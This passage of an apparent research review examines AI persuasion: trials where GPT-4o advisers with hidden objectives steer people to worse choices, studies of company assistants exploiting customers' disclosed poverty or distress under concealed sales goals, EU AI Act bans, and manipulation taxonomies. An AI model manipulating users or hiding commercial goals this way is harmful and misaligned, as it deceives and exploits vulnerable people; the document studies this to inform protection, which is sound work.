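| Client's vulnerability | Rating without the profile | Rating with the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium, question about money | 5 | about 5 |
| Medium, question about health | 5 | about 4 |
| High | 5 | 3 |

A 5 means "safe" and a 3 means "somewhat unsafe". The answers were identical in both columns, so the ratings changed only because the rater knew more. The pattern was similar for all three chatbots.

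The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Kempermann and colleagues did not compare the model's ratings with those of human experts, and a model that has just read about someone's debts and illnesses may give almost any advice a lower rating. The professionals had also begun each profile by describing the risks that bad advice would pose to the client, which likely made advice look riskier.

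The ratings measure how safe the advice is *if the user acts on it*. In terms of the calculation above, the study varies the loss and assumes that everyone follows the advice, so it covers Karel's side of the problem but not susceptibility.

Real users often mention their circumstances, which might help the chatbot give safer advice. In a second study, the researchers added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question. They chose the facts using two separate rankings. Professionals ranked them by how much they mattered for safe advice, and regular users of language models ranked them by how likely they would be to mention them. Neither set of facts fully closed the gap between the two kinds of rating. A chatbot may therefore need to ask about people's circumstances, not just wait for users to mention them.

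### Advisers with a hidden objective

People who tell a chatbot about their troubles usually assume that it will use the information to help them. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 233 people to test what happens when an AI adviser has another objective. A revised version of the paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026.

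Each participant considered three imaginary decisions. Some were about money, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and others were about emotional problems, such as a fight with a close friend. Each decision had four options, one of which was clearly best. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an adviser based on GPT-4o and rated them again.

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three advisers. The first was neutral and tried to help. The second had a hidden goal of promoting a particular worse option. The third had the same goal and a set of established manipulation techniques. The table shows results from the 2025 version.

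| Result | Neutral adviser | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money: switched to a worse option | 28% | 61% | 60% |
| Money: switched to the best option | 32% | 5% | 4% |
| Money: found the adviser helpful | 98% | 87% | 79% |
| Emotional: switched to a worse option | 13% | 42% | 42% |
| Emotional: switched to the best option | 28% | 12% | 13% |
| Emotional: found the adviser helpful | 87% | 86% | 76% |

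The adviser with the hidden objective harmed people by leading them to worse options and depriving them of the help that the neutral adviser gave. Most of them still found the adviser with the hidden objective helpful. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) sensibly concludes that a satisfaction survey cannot show whether advice helps the person who receives it.

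According to Nonalgorithmic, the published version reports that the hidden objective multiplied the odds of preferring a worse option by about five to eight. The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* (2026) reported this as choosing worse options five to eight times *as often*, which is a different and much larger effect. In the emotional decisions above, the odds rose fivefold, from 0.147 to 0.733, but the share preferring a worse option rose from 12.8% to 42.3%, or 3.3 times as high.

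Sabour and colleagues also concluded in 2025 that people were more susceptible in decisions about money, because 49% switched to worse options, against 32% in emotional decisions. But these percentages include people who talked to the neutral adviser, many of whom also made worse choices about money. Compared with the neutral adviser, the adviser with a hidden objective increased switching by nearly the same amount in both cases, about 33 percentage points for money and 30 for emotional problems. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure for the neutral adviser in decisions about money (36%), which would make the effect smaller for money than for emotional problems. The published version, however, reports a larger effect for money, with shifts of up to 38 points against 20, so whether people are more susceptible in decisions about money depends on which analysis one uses.

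Giving the adviser manipulation techniques as well as a hidden objective made little difference, possibly because the techniques made its motives easier to spot. In decisions about money, 29% of people whose adviser had the techniques mentioned a possible ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13% of those whose adviser had only the hidden objective and none of those with the neutral adviser.

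The trial provides little evidence about vulnerable people, because the researchers rightly screened out anyone whose physical or mental health might have put them at risk of distress. Unemployed participants seemed more likely to make worse financial choices than those with full-time jobs, but the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). Lower self-esteem was associated with worse financial choices (*p* = 0.03), but the analysis included several characteristics, so this result needs to be replicated. The decisions were also imaginary, and someone who prefers an overpriced fitness tracker on a questionnaire might reconsider when asked to pay for it.

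### Exploiting what a customer reveals

Jiang and colleagues studied whether a company's AI assistant would exploit a customer's difficulties if it were given a commercial goal. A company that puts an assistant on its website writes instructions for it that customers never see, and these may include such a goal.

In one example, an airline customer who is very short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a commercial goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When instructed to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

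The full study, from November 2026, tested 15 models on 540 everyday decisions with two options each. The researchers first recorded which option each model recommended when it had no goal, and dropped decisions where its recommendation varied. They then made the other option the company's goal. If the model recommended that option more often, the instructions were responsible.

The customers' messages came in pairs that differed by one sentence. For example, one customer wrote that money was extremely tight, and an otherwise identical customer (the matched control) wrote that money was not an issue. Two other language models then judged whether each reply *exploited* what the customer had revealed, meaning it used the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure to choose the company's option, decide at once or stop asking other people. Expressing sympathy did not count.

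Jiang and colleagues measured targeting with a difference of differences:

targeting = (*V*₁ − *V*₀) − (*C*₁ − *C*₀)

*V* is the share of replies that exploited the customer's situation when the customer revealed a difficulty, and *C* is the share for the matched control. The subscript is 1 when the assistant had a commercial goal and 0 when it had none. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

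| Customer's message | No goal | Commercial goal | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money is tight | 5% | 27% | 22 points |
| Money is not an issue | 3% | 15% | 12 points |
| Difference | 2 points | 12 points | **10 points** |

The increase of 22 points overstates how much the goal makes the assistant target poor customers, because the goal makes it pushier with everyone. It also exploits well-off customers 12 points more often, perhaps by telling them that they can easily afford an upgrade. Subtracting 12 from 22 leaves 10 points, which is the extra exploitation that the goal causes specifically for people who are short of money. Comparing only the two figures in the "commercial goal" column would overstate this effect by 2 points, because the assistant was already 2 points more likely to exploit the poorer customer when it had no goal.

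The tests covered nine models with downloadable weights and six closed ones. The assistant had a goal but no instruction to disguise it.

| What the customer revealed | Matched control | Targeting, nine open models | Targeting, six closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety and unclear thinking | Calm | 6.7 points | 8.7 points |
| Very little money | Money not an issue | 10.4 points | 9.0 points |
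| Little understanding of the subject | Some detailed knowledge | −3.4 points | −6.8 points |
| Nobody to talk to | Family and friends to talk to | 0.0 points | −0.6 points |

The assistants targeted distress and poverty but not ignorance or isolation. The negative figures don't mean that ignorance protects people, because the control customers claimed to know the subject, and the assistants apparently exploited that claim even more often than they exploited ignorance. The result might have been different if the control customers had revealed nothing about their knowledge.

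The difficulty an assistant exploited also depended on what it was promoting. When the company's option was more expensive or quicker, the open models targeted distress by 14.5 points and lack of money by 5.7. When the option meant going without a protection, such as an inspection of a used car, they targeted lack of money by 12.7 points and distress by only 1.7. This fits Luna's view that a difficulty makes someone vulnerable to some things and not others. Some options were dangerous. In one reply, a model gave a customer's anxiety as a reason to rest at home after a head injury instead of going to hospital.

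Most of the models exploited vulnerable customers, but not all did. Fourteen of the 15 promoted the company's option, and 12 targeted customers who were distressed or short of money. But GPT-6.1-sol promoted the option in only about 2% of replies, and GPT-5.4-mini was less likely to exploit customers who were short of money than those who were not. It advised one customer who was short of money not to pay for the seat selection it was supposed to sell. The newest Gemini model tested, by contrast, had targeting effects of about 20 points for both distress and lack of money.

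The study has important limits. Each conversation consisted of one message and one reply, and the judges agreed less about exploitation than about whether a reply promoted the company's option. The study also involved no real customers, so it shows what assistants write but not whether anyone follows it. Sabour and colleagues' trial shows that people do follow advisers with hidden objectives, but it excluded the people most at risk. Nobody seems to have tested whether people in distress or debt are more likely than others to give in to this kind of pressure. Testing this ethically would be hard, though researchers could use choices where a mistake does no harm, or study complaints from real customers.

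### What European law covers

Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the system has the objective or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or another person.

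This prohibition comes close to listing fixed groups, but it also requires exploitation and harm, so merely selling a phone to a pensioner is not an offence. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that the distortion must go beyond "lawful persuasion", which is transparent, allows free and informed consent, and complies with other laws. An assistant with a concealed sales target would have trouble meeting the transparency condition.

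The airline customer might well have a "specific economic situation", but losing $270 may not be significant harm. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* covers significant harm under the neighbouring ban in Article 5(1)(a), where the factors include how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A harm that is minor for most people may therefore be serious for a child or a disabled person. By that standard, $270 could matter more if the customer needed it for rent, or if the airline did the same to thousands of people.

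Loneliness and grief probably fall outside Article 5(1)(b). Neither is an age or a disability, and people at every level of income and social standing experience both. The Commission takes this view of loneliness, although it accepts that heavy debt or temporary unemployment can count. The article may still protect some lonely people, because it covers vulnerabilities "due to" age or disability. An 85-year-old who is lonely because she can no longer leave the house has such a vulnerability, so a company that exploited it might break the rule, while one that exploited a student's loneliness might not. Grief that developed into a disabling illness might also qualify.

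The case for covering high trust is weaker, because trust is not a social or economic situation and Lee and See's review gives little reason to treat it as a sign of vulnerability. The distress that Jiang and colleagues' assistants exploited is not on the list either, unless it came from a disability or from something like debt. The customer with the head injury may therefore have less protection under this rule than the airline customer, despite facing much worse harm.

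Article 5(1)(a) fills part of the gap by banning harmful subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, whoever the target is. One of the European Commission's examples is a companion app that uses humanlike features and emotional cues to make its users dependent, with a risk of suicidal behaviour. Another is a wellbeing chatbot that pushes people to exercise without rest or water. Such a chatbot could break the law even if its makers intended no harm.

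Authorities applying Article 5(1)(a) normally ask whether a technique would impair the decisions of an *average* member of the group it targets. That standard could fail to protect someone with unusual difficulties, so the guidelines allow authorities to consider a particular individual in some cases, such as when the manipulation is highly personalised. The guidelines also excuse companies from harm caused by outside events they could not reasonably foresee, such as a user's bereavement. But once the user has told the chatbot about the bereavement, the company would find it harder to claim that it didn't know.

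These bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. The amendment added two prohibitions to Article 5, which have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). It removed none, so the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities remains in force. Courts may still interpret that ban differently from the Commission. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) states that the guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

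Because a harmful effect is enough under both rules, an authority does not have to prove what the company intended. That could matter a great deal in practice, because a hidden commercial goal can be hard to detect from an assistant's replies. When Jiang and colleagues' assistants were told to hide their goal, two people judged whether there was a commercial goal behind each of 50 sampled replies. They were right only 56% and 66% of the time, and guessing would have been right about half the time.

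## Whether personal traits predict who is influenced

Suppose a company wants to protect the users whom its chatbot influences most. It gives everyone a questionnaire at sign-up and adds warnings to the conversations of those with the highest scores. This plan, like any classification of people by susceptibility, depends on four premises:

1. The same chatbot, arguing in the same way, changes some people's minds more than others'.
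2. These differences last, so someone who is easy to influence this week will still be easy to influence next month.
3. They hold across topics and across chatbots.
4. A questionnaire can detect them in advance.

If only premise 4 is false, some people are more susceptible than others, but the company can't find them by asking. If premise 2 or 3 is false, the company would do better to look at topics, chatbots and moments than at kinds of people.

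### How much people differ

After the same kind of conversation, some people's ratings change far more than others'. In Moore and colleagues' experiment with GPT-5, about half of the participants' ratings barely changed, and the rest changed a lot. This difference doesn't establish premise 1, because people answer the same question a little differently each time, and a language model gives each person different arguments. The participants whose ratings changed a lot had also received more emotional appeals, so the split may partly reflect what the model wrote.

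A control group helps less than one might hope. If a chatbot moves some people much more than others, ratings should end up more spread out among its users than among the controls. Suppose the controls' ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the chatbot moves half of its users by 16 points and the other half not at all, wherever they started. The effects then have a standard deviation of 8 points, and the users' ratings have one of

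√(25² + 8²) ≈ 26.2

Even with 1,000 people in each group, a difference between 25 and 26.2 could easily be due to chance. Experimenters therefore usually compare kinds of people they can identify beforehand, such as old and young or left-wing and right-wing.

Political scientists who make such comparisons have often found little difference. In 2020, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck reported 59 experiments on advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign. The effects were small and varied little with the advertisement, its sponsor or the viewer. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock argues that this is the usual pattern, and that the same information moves Democrats and Republicans in the same direction by about the same amount, even though they start far apart. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) cites Coppock's work in a debate about whether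 people are credulous, with biases that a persuader can exploit, or canny about what they accept.

If Coppock is right, an argument that raises average support among a policy's supporters from 70 to 75 should raise it among opponents from 30 to about 35. But people within each group could still respond very differently. Half of each group might move by 10 points and the rest not at all. The evidence is therefore strong that party and age don't predict who is influenced, but weaker that no unmeasured trait does.

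The largest experiments with chatbots did find a much larger effect on one group, people who initially disagreed with the model's position. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, the average effect was 9.4 points out of 100 overall and 15.2 points among those who had initially disagreed.

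This is partly because someone who already rates a policy at 95 out of 100 can raise their rating by only 5 points. Disagreement also varies by issue, so it isn't a personal trait. A man who opposes rent controls but supports a new railway may be easy to move on the first issue and hard to move on the second, simply because the model's messages support both.

The 9.4-point average also limits how rare susceptible people can be. If the models could influence only a tenth of people, those people would have had to move by 94 points on average.

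### Four weeks of conversations in Italy

Researchers have to study the same people repeatedly to find out whether differences last. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*. In spring 2025, 770 Italian adults had one conversation a week for four weeks. Each person talked to the same model (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek V3 or a Mistral model) about the same topic (climate change, anxiety over mathematics or health misinformation) every week.

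Each conversation began with the participant writing at least 50 words and continued for ten turns. On-screen suggestions encouraged participants to challenge the model, for instance by asking whether it was sure. According to *Talk2AI*, which describes the dataset, the models were instructed to point out fallacies in the participant's arguments, keep replies to about 100 words and not let the participant change the subject. The instructions did not give the models a conclusion to argue for.

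After each conversation, participants rated how convinced they were of their initial arguments, how much the conversation had changed their opinion and how human it had felt. They also said how they would split an imaginary €100 between themselves and a relevant charity.

Trust in language models was the best predictor of how much people said their opinion had changed. People also reported more change if they were more agreeable, more extraverted or higher in need for cognition. Their convictions hardly moved from week to week, and those who were very convinced after the first conversation mostly stayed that way.

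Carrillo and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in people's answers their statistical model explained. The table divides this variation into three parts, rounded to whole percentages.

| Answer | Measured characteristics | Other lasting differences between people | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | 11% | 33% | 56% |
| Self-reported opinion change | 17% | 38% | 45% |
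| How human the model seemed | 21% | 43% | 36% |
| Money kept | 6% | 38% | 57% |

Besides traits, the measured characteristics include the topic, the chatbot, the participant's age and education, the emotional tone of the conversation and the number of fallacies in it. Traits alone therefore explain at most 17% of the variation in self-reported opinion change, and probably less.

The next column shows how much more variation the model explains when it includes each person's usual level, estimated from their four answers. For opinion change, the explained share rises from 17% to 55%. This 38-point gain means that people answered fairly consistently from week to week in ways the measured characteristics did not predict. With those characteristics held constant, two answers from the same person would correlate at about 0.46 (the 38% divided by the 83% of variation that the characteristics leave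 unexplained).

This is some support for premise 2, but the consistency could come from how people use the scale rather than from how susceptible they are. Someone who always puts a slider near the top would look just as stable, and many participants did favour the ends and the midpoint. The study can't support premise 3, because each participant kept the same topic and chatbot. A woman who reported a large shift in opinion about climate change every week might have reported none about health.

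The result is discouraging for premise 4, because the questionnaires on trust, personality and need for cognition left most of the consistent differences between people's answers unexplained.

Carrillo and colleagues did better with a random forest, a method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. It explained 34% of the variation in self-reported opinion change, but its typical error was still about 25 points out of 100, compared with about 31 for guessing the average every time. Each person appears in the data four times, so some of the method's accuracy may come from matching people to their other conversations.

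### Are only susceptible people persuaded?

The paper's title claims more than its data can support. Everyone in the study discussed their topic with a language model, so there was no control group to show what the conversations changed. The study therefore did not measure susceptibility, defined as the difference a conversation makes.

The main outcome also depends on people knowing what influenced them. Someone who trusts AI may report a change because the conversation changed their mind, or because they think of AI as something they learn from. Carrillo and colleagues accept that these reports reflect a feeling of having been influenced more than lasting belief change.

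Steady conviction ratings also don't show that people resisted. Participants rated their conviction only after each conversation, so a drop in everyone's conviction during the first one would not have shown up in the ratings.

Even if the outcome were measured perfectly, an association with trust could not show that only trusting people are influenced. If trusting people's opinions moved by 12 points and distrustful people's by 6, trust would be a good predictor, but the distrustful people would still have been influenced.

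People who stay in a study for a month may also be unusual. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 completed all four conversations, and the researchers kept 770 of them. People who disliked talking to the models were probably more likely to leave, which would make the remaining participants more alike in how much they trusted the models.

The researchers measured trust with the TILLMI scale but dropped its statement about always having the final word, which fitted poorly with the others. The remaining seven statements measured a single attitude and worked the same way in all four weeks. Researchers need this consistency to compare scores over time, but it doesn't mean that each person's trust stayed the same.

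### A questionnaire compared with actual changes of answer

Jones and colleagues measured a firmer outcome, whether people switched to the advisor's answer. Students in their first three experiments also filled in the StP-II questionnaire. The link between scores and switching was weak in each experiment, though always in the expected direction. In the combined data, the chance of being persuaded was 3.9 percentage points higher for each extra standard deviation on the questionnaire.

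If the advisor persuades 70% of people with average scores, it would persuade about 74% of those one standard deviation above the average and 66% of those one standard deviation below. About two thirds of people score within that range, so for most people the questionnaire changes the prediction by less than 4 percentage points.

Suppose a company with 1,000 users warns the 500 with the highest scores. If the scores follow a bell curve and the warnings have no effect, the chatbot would persuade about 73% of the warned users and 67% of the others. The warnings would therefore reach about 366 of the 700 people whom the chatbot persuades. Warning 500 users chosen at random would reach about 350.

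Need for cognition accounted for most of the link. People who scored lower on it were easier to persuade, again by 3.9 points per standard deviation, so its six statements predicted persuasion as well as the whole questionnaire. After correction for testing ten subscales, the result was statistically significant for changes in confidence (*p* = 0.009) but just short of significance for switching (*p* = 0.054). Jones and colleagues suggest that people low in need for cognition may be less willing to make the effort needed to resist a fluent, detailed argument.

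Two other explanations are possible. Students answered the questionnaire after the conversations, so having just given in to an advisor may have affected how they described themselves. People who dislike effortful thinking may also change their answers more often even when nobody argues with them. The analysis accounted for how confident each person had been, but the experiments had no group that simply answered the questions again.

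A person's confidence about the particular question mattered much more than the trait. People who started with the right answer had an estimated 82% chance of being talked out of it if they were 50% confident, and a 60% chance if they were 90% confident. That 22-point difference is nearly three times the 8-point difference between people one standard deviation above and below the average StP-II score. The same person may be sure about one question and unsure about the next, so a score at sign-up can't capture their confidence on each question.

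### Expertise and personality

The evidence on whether experts are harder to persuade is mixed. The students rated their own knowledge of physics, logic and probability. Those who gave themselves higher ratings were slightly more confident and more accurate, but no harder to persuade. However, only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", and the questions were puzzles that people often get wrong, so the experiments are weak evidence of how a physicist would respond to bad advice about physics.

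*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found the opposite with investment decisions. Participants ranked stocks, saw an AI argue for a different ranking and then ranked the stocks again. Those who rated their expertise lower moved their rankings further towards the AI's. So did those whose first ranking was further from the AI's. If the less expert participants started further away, they had more room to move, and expertise may explain less than it seems to.

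Self-rated expertise also differs from susceptibility to a particular source. Participants who rated themselves as more expert were influenced less, even though they trusted the AI's morals more.

Personality has not reliably predicted influence either. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment about flood barriers, none of the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) predicted how much confidence people lost in the experts, and neither did knowledge of AI. This conflicts with Carrillo and colleagues' results for agreeableness and extraversion. Yazan and colleagues could have missed weak effects because each participant had only one conversation, but Carrillo and colleagues measured each trait with just two statements and relied on people's own reports of change.

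### Why need for cognition points both ways

People high in need for cognition were harder to persuade in Jones and colleagues' experiments but reported more opinion change in Carrillo and colleagues' study. The studies differ in many ways that could explain this.

| | Jones and colleagues | Carrillo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Students at an American university | Italian adults aged 18 to 69 |
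| Subject | Factual questions with a right answer | Climate, mathematics anxiety or health misinformation |
| What the AI did | Argued for an assigned answer, often a false one | Criticised the participant's reasoning |
| Outcome | Switching answers or changing confidence | Self-reported opinion change |
| Questionnaire | After the conversations | Before each conversation |
| Statements about need for cognition | All describe a dislike of thinking | Four describe a liking for it, two a dislike |

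Careful thought may have led to different responses in different tasks. Someone who enjoys thinking may spot the flaw in a false argument about physics and take fair criticism of their own argument seriously. In both cases they would be responding to the quality of what they read, as the elaboration likelihood model predicts. Giving the same people sound and unsound arguments would test this explanation.

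The conflict may also come from how the studies measured change. People who enjoy thinking may pay more attention to small changes in their own views, or they may like to see themselves as open to argument. Either would lead them to report more change without actually changing more.

Differences in the samples' age and nationality seem less likely to explain the reversal. They could well change the strength of the relationship, but there is no obvious reason why they would reverse it.

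The wording of a questionnaire may affect which traits seem to predict persuadability. Some people tend to agree with whatever statements they are given, a habit psychologists call acquiescence. In the StP-II, a person with this habit agrees with statements such as "I would rather do something that requires little thought" and so appears to be low in need for cognition. If the same habit leads them to go along with an advisor, low need for cognition will seem to make people persuadable even if it doesn't.

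In the Italian questionnaire, someone with the same habit agrees that they like complex problems, so they appear high in need for cognition. They also agree with the trust statements and may choose a high number when asked how much their opinion changed. This would make both trust and need for cognition seem to increase persuasion.

So acquiescence alone could produce both results, but only if the Italian result comes from the four positively worded statements. The answers to that questionnaire did separate those four statements from the two about disliking thought. *Talk2AI* treats the two groups as a desire to think and persistence in thinking, but the split may just reflect the statements' wording. Researchers could check by using equal numbers of positive and negative statements. If acquiescence is responsible, it is a real individual difference, but a different one from need for cognition.

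### What personalisation adds

If different arguments persuade different people, a chatbot should be more persuasive when it has information about the person it is talking to. Studies of personalisation therefore indirectly test how much people differ in what persuades them.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried three methods of personalisation. They gave models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, trained models on conversations that included such information along with nine facts such as age and party, and used a program with access to all this information to select the most persuasive replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive.

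Two techniques designed to fit the listener did worse than that simple instruction. One was moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's values. The other was deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the listener's experiences.

These results fit Coppock's view that the same information moves different people by similar amounts, but they don't prove it. The models without a profile could still adapt to what people wrote during the conversation, so the 0.43 points measure only what a profile adds to that tailoring. Other facts about a person may also be more useful for tailoring than age, party and a statement of opinion. The newest models in these experiments date from early 2025, and later ones may make better use of a profile.

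Carrillo and colleagues cite a more alarming figure from a debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues with 820 people. When GPT-4 was given basic facts about its opponent, its odds of changing the opponent's opinion were 82% higher than a human debater's. But this comparison combines the effect of the personal facts with the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4. If GPT-4 is the better debater even without the facts, the 82% figure overstates what they contributed.

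Results from studies of written messages are similarly mixed. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared charity appeals that were generic, personalised to the reader or personalised to somebody else. Correctly personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in the other. Appeals personalised to somebody else did worse than both in each study, perhaps because readers felt the message wasn't meant for them. Fit therefore matters, but a persuader may lose more from a wrong guess about the reader than it gains from a right one. Hölbling and colleagues found only one study in their review that had explicitly personalised a language model's messages, so there was little earlier research on the question.

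Noticing personalisation does not seem to protect people from being influenced. Participants in *Annie, Are You Okay?* easily recognised when the AI used their personal circumstances in its argument, but they still moved towards its ranking of the stocks and did not think worse of the AI.

A chatbot could also adapt to someone's passing state. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave 24 people virtual-reality headsets that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In two of the conversations, the model received these readings after every turn, along with instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. People moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of the conversations with readings and 26% of those without.

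This is a much larger difference than profiles have produced, but it comes from a very small study. Wei and colleagues also removed the instruction to adapt whenever they removed the heart-rate readings, so the experiment can't show whether accurate readings matter. The adapted replies asked fewer questions, and this more assertive style might have been persuasive regardless of the person's heart rate. A better comparison would keep the instruction but give the model somebody else's heart rate.

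### Predicting belief change from the conversation

Researchers can also study what was said to someone and how they replied, rather than their personal traits. For *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) collected conversations between GPT-4o and 1,035 people in Britain and the United States. Participants asked for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing, and some of the chatbots had a hidden aim. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

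The researchers then gave four language models each transcript and the person's first rating, and asked them to predict the second rating. They repeated this with the person's demographic details and Big Five scores added. The table shows how strongly the predicted changes correlated with the real ones.

| Model making the prediction | Without personal details | With personal details |
|---|---|---|
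| GPT-4o | 0.460 | 0.453 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.436 | 0.430 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.409 | 0.410 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.384 | 0.424 |

Personal details helped only DeepSeek, which still did worse with them than GPT-4o did without them. This suggests that these details add little to what a transcript reveals, although language models may just be bad at using personality scores. A statistical method trained on thousands of real cases might find patterns that these models missed.

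The predictions were far from precise. A correlation of 0.46 corresponds to about 21% of the variation, and GPT-4o's typical error was 20 points. Since the real changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, predicting the average change for everyone would have been nearly as accurate.

Some of this modest success may come from information other than the argument. The models were given each person's first rating, and someone who starts at 95 has far more room to fall than to rise. They were also given the participant's replies, which might include "you've convinced me", and recognising that someone has changed their mind is easier than predicting that they will.

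Spotting manipulation was even less useful for this purpose. Shen and colleagues applied several existing methods for detecting deceptive or manipulative language to the same conversations, and almost none of the scores correlated with how far people's beliefs moved. The exception was a general rating of persuasiveness, with a correlation of only 0.14. A company that flagged manipulative wording might catch behaviour it should stop, but it would not learn which users had been affected.

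Predictions made during a conversation could be more useful than a questionnaire at sign-up, because they can take into account the topic and the user's doubts at that moment. A company could use them to decide when to show a warning, but also to persuade users. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict belief change, then had it choose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This made openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive and commercial ones about 0.6 points more persuasive, without anyone taking a personality test.

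## Published classifications and how they were made

Security specialists, AI researchers and at least one independent writer have published lists of the ways AI can influence people. These lists classify techniques, states of mind or signs in a conversation, so two of them can use the same word, such as "vulnerability" or "authority", for quite different things. None sorts people into fixed types, which seems wise given how little personal traits have predicted so far.

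### Techniques and the weaknesses they use

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed et al., 2024) presents an early classification, mainly of what a model does to influence someone, such as building rapport, behaving like a person or tailoring its messages. It covers users under "contextual conditions", the circumstances that make harmful persuasion more or less likely. These include the audience's predispositions, meaning whatever people themselves bring to the conversation.

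The map is based on a review of earlier research, not an experiment. It allows for the same technique being more dangerous for some people than for others. But trust, loneliness and a dislike of effortful thinking would all count as predispositions, so the map gives little detail about how people differ.

The Cognitive Attack Taxonomy, a wiki that draws on work by Canham and colleagues, treats the mind as something an attacker might hack. It is meant to give security specialists a shared vocabulary. By August 2024 it had more than 350 entries, according to a conference talk listing, BSides Las Vegas' *Hacking Things That Think* (2024). Some entries concern AI models or animals. The entries about people are varied, and the first few dozen names in the alphabetical index include deference to authority, anchoring and boredom.

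Entries in the wiki fall into three classes. A vulnerability is an ordinary feature of the mind that someone could misuse, an exploit is the mechanism that misuses it, and a technique is a practical way of triggering the exploit. In one example, the vulnerability is people's need to reciprocate, and the exploit is making them feel they owe something. The technique is to ask for something large, expect a refusal, and then ask for the smaller thing one wanted all along. A chatbot selling boiler insurance could do this by proposing a five-year plan and, when the customer refuses, offering a one-year plan.

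A "vulnerability" in this list need not be a weakness or likely to lead to harm. Nearly everyone returns favours, for example, and people could hardly cooperate if they didn't. The list is therefore more useful for explaining how an attack works than for predicting who will fall for it.

Some entries distinguish between people. The "Mosquito", a device that uses a high-pitched hum to drive teenagers away from a place, works only on those young enough to hear it. Each entry also has a "multiplier" field, which lists factors that strengthen or weaken the effect. Decision fatigue, for example, gets worse when someone has to choose between very similar options.

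The wiki also grades the evidence for each entry as theoretical, proof of concept, observed in the wild, in common use or well established. These grades usefully separate speculation from experience, but they mix how often criminals use a technique with how well it works. Emails about a fake inheritance could be "in common use" even if only one recipient in 100,000 replied.

*CATv.2.0*, a draft second version of the Cognitive Attack Taxonomy, sorts attacks into four layers: the body, the individual's thinking, relationships with others, and formal rules. Flashing images that trigger seizures belong to the body layer, and pressure to conform belongs to the relationships layer. The relationships layer requires other people to be present, but they may be "real or perceived". A chatbot's praise might therefore belong to this layer for a user who feels that someone is there, and to the thinking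 layer for a user who does not.

The CCS-7, short for Cognitive Cybersecurity Suite, has seven categories, including false authority, confusion about where information came from, and mental overload. It draws on research on human thinking but is used mostly to test AI models. Its human evidence comes from a trial with 151 participants, in which people who took a three-minute lesson called "Think First, Verify Always" scored about 8 percentage points higher on a set of tasks than people who did not. *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (2025) cites the trial as evidence that some interventions make people less susceptible to manipulation through AI.

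That is a decent result for a three-minute lesson, but it doesn't show that the seven categories are distinct. Advice to slow down and check could help with all seven problems if they shared a single cause, such as haste. To justify seven categories, researchers would have to show that someone can do badly on one and well on another.

### Benson's list of states

The Cognitive Susceptibility Taxonomy is the longest of these lists that is devoted to people using AI. It describes recurring states that can trigger an AI system's failures, make them worse or hide them. Its sole author, Peter Benson, writes the newsletter Neural Horizons from Auckland and published the taxonomy on Substack. He intends it for designers, companies and regulators, and says it is not a diagnosis of weak people. The manual had reached version 0.7.3 by March 2026, and its numbering runs to at least H34.

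Neural Horizons applies a dozen of the entries to chatbots that take the user's side:

| Entry | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| H2 | Automation over-reliance | Depending on the system when one should check or ask a person |
| H3 | Confirmation-loop bias | Hearing mainly interpretations that fit one's own story |
| H4 | Illusion of authority | Mistaking polish and confidence for expertise |
| H6 | Parasocial attachment | Becoming emotionally dependent on the system |
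| H8 | Responsibility diffusion | Feeling less answerable because the AI was involved |
| H14 | Emotional co-regulation offloading | Leaving the system to manage one's feelings |
| H20 | Narrative coherence bias | Taking a tidy explanation for a true one |
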